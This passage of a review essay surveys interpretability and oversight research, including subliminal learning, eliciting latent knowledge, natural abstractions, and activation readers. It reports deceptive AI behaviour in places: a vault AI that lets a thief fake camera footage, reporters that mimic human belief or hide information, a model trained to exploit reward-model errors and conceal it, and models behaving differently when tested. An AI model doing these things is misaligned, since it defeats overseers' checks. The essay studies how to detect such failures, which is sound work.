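| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

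Even the lowest of these shares is far above chance. The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually very weak.

A test can easily miss the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When they asked the student about animals under the system prompt used in training, it mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent, close to the 8.9 per cent before training. They call the effect an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. That claim now looks too strong, since Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model by training all its weights. The dependence on context is a more lasting problem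 for anyone testing a model.

This case is easier than the others in one respect, because people already understand what it means to love wolves. Only the way the trait reaches the student is unfamiliar. But the researchers knew to ask about wolves because they had chosen the trait themselves. Wang and colleagues could train an opponent to maximise a single score and let it find any weakness that made KataGo lose. No single score covers every trait a student might pick up, so researchers have to think of which traits to ask about.

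Even the right question may not show what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that teachers in these experiments nearly always like the animal being tested. A student that says "owl" more often may therefore have learned to like owls, or only to mention them more.

Reading the training data doesn't help people find the question, but the trait leaves traces there. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. A person who counted the numbers would still have no reason to think of an elephant. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that, in each piece of training text, just five tokens account for about 70 per cent of the difference that the trait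 makes to the tokens' probabilities.

A model can sometimes translate these traces into words. Hu and colleagues' SALVE method, which recovered readable prompts from lists of numbers, also identified the trait in data that had barely changed the student trained on it. A behavioural test of that student would have missed the trait, although a different student, or one trained by a different method, could still have picked it up. Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on examples they had selected from real preference data to covertly encourage flattery or misalignment. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that reflected the hidden trait, while randomly selected examples almost always produced generic prompts.

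*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify the trait without the data, by comparing the changes in the student's weights with directions that stand for words. Like SALVE, this method gives its answer in words. If a student had picked up a trait that no word fits, people would still need a test that revealed it in the student's behaviour, and they could not work out which test to run from the lists of numbers.

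## Theoretical arguments on whether checks in human terms can suffice

A safety team that cannot guess what to test for could train a probe for every concept it can name and monitor all the scores, but geometry limits what the team can learn from them, however many concepts it lists.

### What named-concept scores leave out

In the four-number example near the start, the concept vector was (0, −1, 0, 2), and position A, with activation (2, 0, 1, 3), scored 6. An activation of (2, 2, 1, 4) also scores 6, so a monitor that receives only the score cannot tell the two activations apart. The scores match because the difference between the activations, (0, 2, 0, 1), is at right angles to the concept vector (their dot product is −2 + 2 = 0).

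In a layer with n numbers and k concept vectors, an activation can change in at least n − k independent directions without affecting any concept's score, because each added vector removes at most one such direction. McGrath and colleagues listed 209 human chess concepts, and one of AlphaZero's late layers has 16,384 numbers. Linear probes for all 209 concepts in that layer would miss changes in at least 16,175 independent directions.

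An unnamed concept can partly overlap with the named ones. Suppose its vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 to their span, the set of all combinations of the named vectors. The part inside the span then has length 0.6 and the part outside has length 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The scores reflect only 36 per cent of the vector's squared length. For example, if (1, 0) is the only named vector and (0.6, 0.8) is the machine concept, an increase of 5 in the machine concept changes the activation by (3, 4) and raises the score by 3, as would an increase of 3 in the named concept alone.

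The 209 concepts would capture on average only about 1.3 per cent of the squared length of a random direction in the 16,384-number layer. But concepts aren't random directions, so the real overlap could be much larger.

Detection also depends on how much the score normally varies, so the 36 per cent is not a probability of detection. A rise of 3 is obvious if the score normally stays between −1 and 1, but easy to miss if it normally ranges from −50 to 50. Even a machine concept at right angles to every named vector might always occur with a named concept, whose score would then give a warning, but the monitor would be relying on a correlation that may not hold when the warning is needed.

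The geometry also does not show that the unmonitored directions contain anything harmful. Real inputs may never produce two activations that differ only in those directions, and a difference that never affects the output does no damage. The argument applies only to checks that use named concepts. A check on outcomes would still record a lost game, and a search for new concepts is not limited to the list of known ones.

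### Eliciting latent knowledge

Sometimes people know what they want to ask, but the model has the answer in a form they can't read. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and actuators. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some would stop a thief, while others would let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. Watching the footage is an outcome check, and it fails in the second case because the footage is false.

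To predict the false footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Researchers could therefore train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" But the researchers can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both fit those answers.

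The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. The human simulator instead predicts what a person would conclude from the footage.

| Situation | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
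|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| The camera shows the theft | Yes | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief tampers with the camera clumsily | Yes | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief tampers without leaving visible signs | No | Stolen | Safe |

Training uses only the first three situations, where the answers are identical. If people mislabel some of these, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

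The question about the diamond requires no new concept, since everyone knows what a diamond is, but the predictor's way of representing the room is unfamiliar. The probing studies had a similar ambiguity, because researchers couldn't tell from a good probe score whether the probe had detected a concept or something that usually accompanies it.

### Proposed answers and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a plausible case in which that training would still produce a human simulator. One such case is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world.

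One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with it and label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could think of. The operator might exploit one that observers don't check, and could then label cases that would fool them. But a reporter could fit these labels by simulating an unusually thorough person who checks all 100 flaws, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

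AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but that could take far more computation than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future protein-folding model, which might take much more computation to train if it also had to explain why each protein folds as it does. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, without having to discover it themselves. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people could not use it to label where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

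Since better data may not be enough, they also consider penalties that could make training favour the direct translator.

| What training penalises | Why this might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A complex reporter | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows, but simulating a person does not |
| A slow reporter | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
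| Reliance on late steps in the predictor's computation | A simulator needs the final footage | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
| A reporter that works with many predictors | A simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | A simulator can recognise its own predictor and answer nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator reports obvious tampering but not a nearly identical hidden case | A more elaborate simulator can keep its answers consistent |

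The penalty on late steps fails if, for instance, a thief first makes the camera show the diamond permanently and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the thief controls the camera, a reporter can tell what people will believe, but it must read further into the computation to find out whether the theft happens. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty on slow reporters was more promising, because a well-chosen set of difficult cases might make translation the faster option.

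In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32 for surviving every counterexample listed up to then. The center then published new counterexamples to the main groups of winning ideas.

Several winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help another AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Another winner proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. A direct translator always reports a theft, but a human simulator abruptly switches to "safe" once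 the screen is fast enough to go up between two frames. But small changes in the predictor's activations may not correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can mean that the diamond is gone.

Other researchers have looked for methods that work on typical models, even if they might fail in the worst case. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used unlabeled pairs of contrasting statements to find directions in a language model's activations that correlate with truth. Burns has argued that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. But people who believe a statement also disbelieve its opposite, so the contrast alone cannot separate what is true from what people would believe.

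The counterexamples show that these strategies aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. The size of the problem depends on how much human and machine concepts overlap. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language models mostly use human concepts, and were unsure whether mismatched concepts made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

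### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect a large overlap between human and machine concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, describes it roughly as the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same compact summaries of the world, because these capture what matters for prediction. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review, separates the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account of it, so the hypothesis could be true even if the mathematics does not capture it.

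*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob each explain their observations using latents, which are quantities they do not observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent he uses.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that each of their latents, Λ, fully explains the connection between the observations:

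P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, once Λ is known, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent can also be worked out from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both equations. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measurements in either of two well-separated regions determine the temperature very accurately, and once it is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the other.

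Bob's latent must determine Alice's because it explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and that includes Alice's latent, which each observation determines. The extra condition is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known there is nothing more to learn about it. Alice's latent must then be computable from X₁, and by the same reasoning from X₂.

The guarantee can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, and each of two thermometers independently gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Alice's latent is the room's true state, and Bob's is the first reading. Both explain the correlation between the readings, but Bob's leaves about 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the room is hot.

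Larger samples reduce the uncertainty. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first was mostly heads. The approximate version of the theorem guarantees that any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

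The theorem would be useful in the vault example if the diamond's location were a natural latent. A predictor whose latents explained the same observations would then have to contain the location in some form, so a direct translator would exist. But the theorem doesn't establish that the translator would be simple or that training would find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

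The conditions are also least likely to hold where people most need a check. If the thief can fake the footage, the footage doesn't determine where the diamond is, so the location is not natural over any pair of observations that includes the footage. The theorem also requires both sides to make the same predictions, but a superhuman system is useful partly because it predicts some things better than people do. AlphaZero and a grandmaster may disagree about who will win from a position, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about the concepts behind AlphaZero's estimate. Even when people and machines agree on predictions, a natural latent may not exist.

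### Evidence that models converge

Some of the evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite for convergence comes from comparisons between neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

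Huh and colleagues' main test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the 10 other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly to the picture, and the 10 other captions that the language model represented most similarly to the caption. The score is the average share of pairs that appear in both lists. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared pairs out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

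Their mathematical argument for the hypothesis strictly applies only if pictures and text contain the same information, and they expect convergence only in systems that must do many tasks well. A system built for one purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with how the rest of the world works. AlphaZero only plays board games, so the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about its concepts.

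*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to see what scores chance would produce, then corrected for this. After the correction, most measures of overall arrangement no longer rose with network size, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

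In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the nearest-neighbour result. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 examples to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's may be a caption about the same make. When they compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest 10 items, agreement stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

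In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Keeping the number of neighbours fixed while the collection grows makes the test stricter, so at least some of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' score is expected. The correction for chance can also mislead when researchers pick the best-matching layers. For one family of language models, it turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The trend stayed positive when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, so whether the overall arrangements converge remains an open question.

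Shi and colleagues were less favourable to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which argued that models share a network of relations spanning all the examples. They found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an example to its nearest neighbour, so measuring the network mostly repeated the simpler comparison of nearest neighbours.

Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights looked more alike than trained ones, presumably because they share a design. The trained models were similar mainly in how they process their input, not in how they reach a decision. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus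 on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar activations, since some of the similarity may be spurious.

Even if models converged completely, their shared concepts could still lack human names. AlphaGo and KataGo both chose move 37, although professionals had not expected it. Convergence is more reassuring for models trained on human text and pictures, because their data already reflects human categories. But if Koepke and colleagues are right about the details, a check that uses named concepts could work well for a broad category and still miss a failure that depends on a finer distinction.

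### Whether the overlap will last

Hewitt and colleagues consider the argument that making models larger will be enough to remove the differences between how humans and machines understand things. In a few years, language models went from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code, so the set of things that people and machines both understand has grown quickly. If the trend continues, the remaining differences might disappear.

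They reply that the gap seemed to narrow because machines were approaching human ability from below. Once machines surpass people, the gap will probably widen, because people "do not yet know how to do what we can't". But machines can surpass people through computing power alone, so a wider gap in ability doesn't necessarily mean a wider gap in concepts.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has suggested that both trends could hold at different stages. Evan Hubinger reported this idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and warned that it was his own interpretation. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more familiar. Beyond that point, Olah expects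 the concepts to remain clear but become increasingly alien.

Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. Cammarata's more recent results, in which most neurons in a large language model had one main function, also fit the rise. The post gives no example of the later fall. AlphaZero is far beyond human level at chess, but nobody can tell whether the unexplained part of its later layers contains alien concepts or only unexamined ones. A general-purpose model may be far above human level at one task and below it at another, so different parts of the same model could be at different points on the curve.

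Hubinger suspects that interpretability would fall only if people interpreted models unaided. With AI assistance, they might continue to understand more capable models. But explaining what a model has learned may take far more resources than training it, which is also a problem for the proposal to teach people the vault's physics.

Olah's team also had a way to measure whether its tools could find a fault that nobody had described to the person looking for it. In its "auditing game", one researcher secretly changes a network, perhaps so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The game is a useful test of discovery searches, but the first researcher has to think of the fault, so success is only weak evidence that the tools can find faults that depend on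 concepts people lack.

### When an outcome check is enough

For some failures, the amount of overlap doesn't matter. An outcome check can catch a failure with a non-human cause if people can observe the harm, the trigger occurs during testing, and the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

People may fail to observe a harm even with a camera pointed at it. Those who watch the vault can define theft, but they see only the footage, which can be tampered with. More cameras, some of them watching the others, would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend using several independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a more capable system might fool them all. Harm can also appear after a test ends or outside what it examines. A week-long test can't reveal damage that takes a year to develop, and examining one user's conversation can't reveal an effect that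 is visible only across thousands of users.

The trigger is hard to find mainly because it is rare. If a failure occurs on 1 in 10,000 inputs, 10,000 random tests have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it, yet the system would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Even if all 10,000 tests go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Testers can improve the odds by searching for failures instead of sampling at random, which is how researchers found a weakness in KataGo that years of ordinary play had not revealed. But a search covers only the kinds of input it can generate, so finding nothing doesn't prove that there is no weakness.

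A system can also behave differently in tests without any intention to deceive. The student model that had picked up a preference for wolves hardly showed it without the system prompt used in training. If a system can recognise tests, or responds to some feature that all the tests share, running more such tests won't help. Testers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, or monitor real use closely enough to stop the harm before it spreads.

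## What discovery methods need, and which needs are unmet for safety

Testing and monitoring catch a failure only once it has a visible result, but a discovery search could in principle find the cause earlier. The AlphaZero study is the most complete example of this, because it started with a network's activations and ended with people learning from them. It depended on six ingredients, all of which were available in chess.

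The researchers could look in AlphaZero's activations for concepts nobody had named. AlphaZero's search ranked possible continuations, so they could compare a better choice with a worse one and ignore what the two shared. Grandmasters' games gave them a record of human practice to measure novelty against. They could test whether a candidate concept would transfer by teaching it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. Four grandmasters were close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from a few unexplained examples.

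The sixth ingredient, an objective score, was used indirectly. Game results had shaped the value estimates that ranked the continuations. They also justified treating AlphaZero's move as the correct answer in both teaching tests, which makes sense only because AlphaZero is so much stronger than its pupils.

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because its recorded knowledge is extensive and well defined, and because ratings measure skill. They suggest their method could work on other systems but did not try it. The other approaches have fewer of the things a discovery method needs.

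| Ingredient | AlphaZero | Neologisms | Sparse autoencoders on language models | Biology models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | Activations | Enough access to train an embedding | Activations | Activations |
| Better and worse choices | Preferred and inferior rollouts | Chosen and rejected answers | None, unless researchers add an outcome | None, unless researchers add an outcome |
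| Record of human knowledge | Grandmasters' games | None | None | Databases of annotations, which are incomplete |
| Objective score | Result of the game | Only for simple effects, such as length | Reconstruction error, which does not measure usefulness | Laboratory tests and patient data |
| Weaker learner | Earlier version of AlphaZero | None, though "lack" also worked on other models | None | None, though a simple classifier reused one finding |
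| Experts who learn from examples | Four grandmasters | None tested | None tested | None tested |

A sparse autoencoder lists features without indicating which ones matter. In the successes that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers often used an outcome, such as clicks on headlines, to choose which features to examine. A search for unforeseen failures would also need some way to choose them.

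### What language models lack

Developers can read their own models' activations, and outsiders can do so for models with public weights. Developers also save copies of a model during training, and the earlier copies could serve as weaker learners. A model can easily produce several answers to the same question, but someone still has to decide which answers are better.

Researchers have no agreed score for safety. A refusal to discuss a poison might prevent a murder or leave a worried parent without help. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, but a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. If researchers built their contrasts from the reward model's scores, they would find whatever it rewards, including its mistakes, and could not use the scores to identify those mistakes. Narrower scores,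 such as whether a program passes its tests, each cover only a harm that somebody thought of.

There is also no bounded record of what people know. The closest equivalent is a model's training text, but then anything in it would count as known, even if only one person had ever written it down and nobody checking the model had heard of it. The text would also leave out much that people know but rarely write about. Whether a concept is new to humanity matters less for safety than for teaching, though, because a familiar failure that nobody tested for can do as much damage as an unfamiliar one. Researchers could instead ask whether their existing checks would catch the failure.

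Experts are also harder to find for general-purpose models than for chess. Four people could represent the frontier of chess, but these models work across so many subjects that no small group is near the frontier in all of them.

### What the filters discard

The chess filters kept concepts that a student network could learn and that human games seemed to lack. They would therefore remove any concept the student could not learn, but not every harmful concept.

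The student's score measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a bad habit that the student could learn would score as well as a good one. Work on subliminal learning showed that networks do pass on bad habits. Researchers could tell the two apart by having the student play matches before and after it is taught the concept. A student that agreed with AlphaZero more often but won less would have learned a bad habit. The matches would still miss a weakness that ordinary opponents never exploit.

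The method could miss a serious fault such as KataGo's weakness against rings of stones. It starts from positions where two versions of a program disagree, and several versions of KataGo shared this weakness. It also discards pairs of continuations that differ too little in value and visits, and KataGo's estimates of winning stayed so high in these games that its continuations would probably have had nearly equal values. Even if a candidate concept had survived, the rule for choosing a student might have removed it, because earlier versions with the same fault could have agreed with the finished program too often.

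Researchers can change the filters, since the extraction step doesn't require a concept to be beneficial or teachable. They could start from lost games instead of disagreements, drop the novelty score, and keep the concepts that students fail to learn. These changes would answer the objection in principle, but they would remove much of the evidence that the candidates are real. The many candidates that failed the teachability filter may include some unlearnable concepts, but also familiar ideas and meaningless vectors.

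Instead of testing whether a concept can be taught, researchers could alter the activations along a candidate vector and measure whether bad results became more or less common. A concept that no person or network could learn might still pass this test, and researchers could then monitor or suppress it without understanding it. But they would need a way to recognise a bad result, so the missing safety score would still be a problem.

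### Comparing versions of a model

Comparing two models provides a contrast without anyone having to judge which answers are better. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because these reduce reconstruction error for both models at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some features for each model alone.

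A comparison of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B revealed a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had not known about this difference. When they strengthened the feature, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce protected text, though it mostly made the text up.

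This discovery revealed an unexpected behaviour, but copyright is a familiar concept. The search would probably have missed an unfamiliar one, because Jiralerspong and Bricken tested only features whose automatic descriptions looked concerning. A feature that was hard to describe was therefore unlikely to be tested. They also report that most of the features reserved for one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen, a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four of five training runs, and some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

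Safety teams often need to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of it, and crosscoders may be less useful there. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had difficulty with such pairs of models in preliminary experiments. Comparing two versions also cannot reveal a fault that both share, however sensitive the tool is.

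### Having the model teach its user

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, can hold a conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability to teach people what a model has learned. In their approach, called agentic interpretability, the model tracks what the user understands over several turns and adjusts its explanations. Their example is a hypothetical language-model version of AlphaZero that would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set puzzles to match.

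They also propose measuring success by having the person predict, after the conversation, how the model would classify new cases. If the concept is the model's idea of a good answer, for example, the person guesses which answers the model will rate highly. This test requires a model that researchers can query, but no agreement about what is safe.

The proposal includes hypothetical examples but no experiment. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the resulting interpretation is hard to reproduce because it depends on the path of the conversation, and that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Kim and colleagues largely accept both points. They write that models do not know why they behave as they do, and that other methods may suit high-stakes checks better if a model might be deceptive. They suggest questioning the model while altering its activations,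 though nobody has yet shown that this works. The idea is that a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the interventions reveal.

When a failure is unforeseen, the user doesn't know what to ask and the model may be unable to identify what to report. Interaction seems more promising for improving lessons on a concept that researchers have already extracted. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. The players could then learn why their ideas fail, without having to trust an explanation.

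### AI systems as readers

Researchers have also trained language models to read activations directly. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model called an oracle receives another model's activations and a question about them. When asked for a secret word that the other model had been trained to hint at without saying, the oracle named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Oracles could also identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, from the difference between its activations on innocuous prompts before and after fine-tuning.

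*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, unlike an oracle, does not need a question. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

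These descriptions have helped to explain a real failure. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. People had already noticed the wrong language in the model's answers before the tool helped them find the cause.

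The reader also helped uncover a fault planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had learned to exploit 47 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide this behavior. Auditing agents equipped with the reader could identify the underlying objective without access to the model's training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably do better than agents without one. However, when the reader was trained on a later layer, its output mentioned individual errors but never the reward model itself.

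All of these findings were easy to state in English. A method that describes activations in English can only approximate a concept that has no words, although the reconstruction error might indicate where to look for one. The descriptions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. If the reconstructor repeatedly rebuilds an activation badly, the activation could contain something that English doesn't capture easily, or the verbalizer could have described it poorly.

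### Who checks the reader

The reconstructor provides a weak built-in check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives in descriptions from a public reader for Qwen 2.5. Only about 2 per cent of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive, but most specific claims could evidently be wrong without much effect on the score.

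Two networks trained together can also develop a private code. In Dingeto's artificial stories, where the true content of each activation was known, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording in all five standard runs. An independently trained reconstructor was mostly unaffected by that wording but still relied on the true claims, so swapping reconstructors revealed the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own readers, whose descriptions still worked after being paraphrased or translated into French. Swapping reconstructors would still be a useful routine check.

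Even a description that allows a perfect reconstruction of an activation may not explain it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For instance, descriptions often suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, but less often when researchers made the test more realistic. The same drop would occur if the activation recorded only how artificial the prompt looked.

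Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as a more independent check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout a description of a half-finished poem, then used the reconstructor to turn the edits into a change in the activation. Claude then ended the poem with the new rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but it doesn't show whether the activation represents a belief, a plan or something else.

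Training a reader on the suspect model can make the reader less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that each hid a word but gave hints about it. An oracle trained on the original model recovered the hidden words 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35 per cent for those trained on a model hiding the same word. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, even though the oracle failed to report it. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse any request for the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their reader from the suspect model and succeeded, so this failure is not inevitable.

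*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines whether agreement among an oracle's repeated answers can serve as a probability that they are right. Agreement could help catch answers the oracle makes up at random, but it would miss a systematic error, which the oracle would repeat each time.

Better training solves only some of these problems. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained readers to describe the range of activations that fit a description rather than a single activation. This slowed the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy at the end of training. But some of their readers' skills declined with longer training even as reconstruction improved. After early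 training, the readers also got no better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer.

Researchers can check a reader against planted secrets, a second reader and interventions. But nearly all the planted secrets have been things people could name. For a concept nobody can name, a better test is whether the reader's findings help predict what the model will do next.

### An experiment with hidden failures in code

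Researchers could try the AlphaZero procedure on a language model using programming tasks, because software tests can stand in for the result of a game. The experiment would need a model with public weights and checkpoints saved during training, and several thousand software repair tasks. Each task would have visible tests that the model can run and hidden tests that check whether its repair broke anything else or opened a security hole.

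1. The model attempts each task many times. Researchers look for pairs of attempts at the same task that both pass the visible tests, but only one of which passes the hidden tests. They keep the pairs where the finished model assigns a higher average probability per token to the failing attempt and an earlier version prefers the working one.
2. They group pairs with similar differences in activation. For each group, they find the sparsest vector on which every failing attempt outscores its working partner by a fixed margin.
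3. They test whether the vector identifies failing attempts on new tasks better than vectors built after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. They also suppress the vector while the model works and see whether hidden failures become rarer without more visible ones.
4. In place of the novelty filter, they run probes for known faults, standard code-checking tools and an AI reviewer. They keep a vector if it predicts failures that all of these miss.
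5. Forty experienced programmers take a lesson. Half study examples that score high on the vector, and half study failing attempts chosen at random. Each programmer then predicts which of 50 new attempts will fail the hidden tests. The researchers continue to monitor any vector that the programmers cannot learn.

Scores of 70 and 60 per cent for the two groups of programmers would differ by about five standard errors if every answer were independent. The real uncertainty would be larger, because programmers differ in skill and judge the same attempts. In the earlier screening of 1,000 candidate vectors, about 50 useless ones would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance, so the researchers would need to confirm the vectors that passed on another set of unseen tasks.

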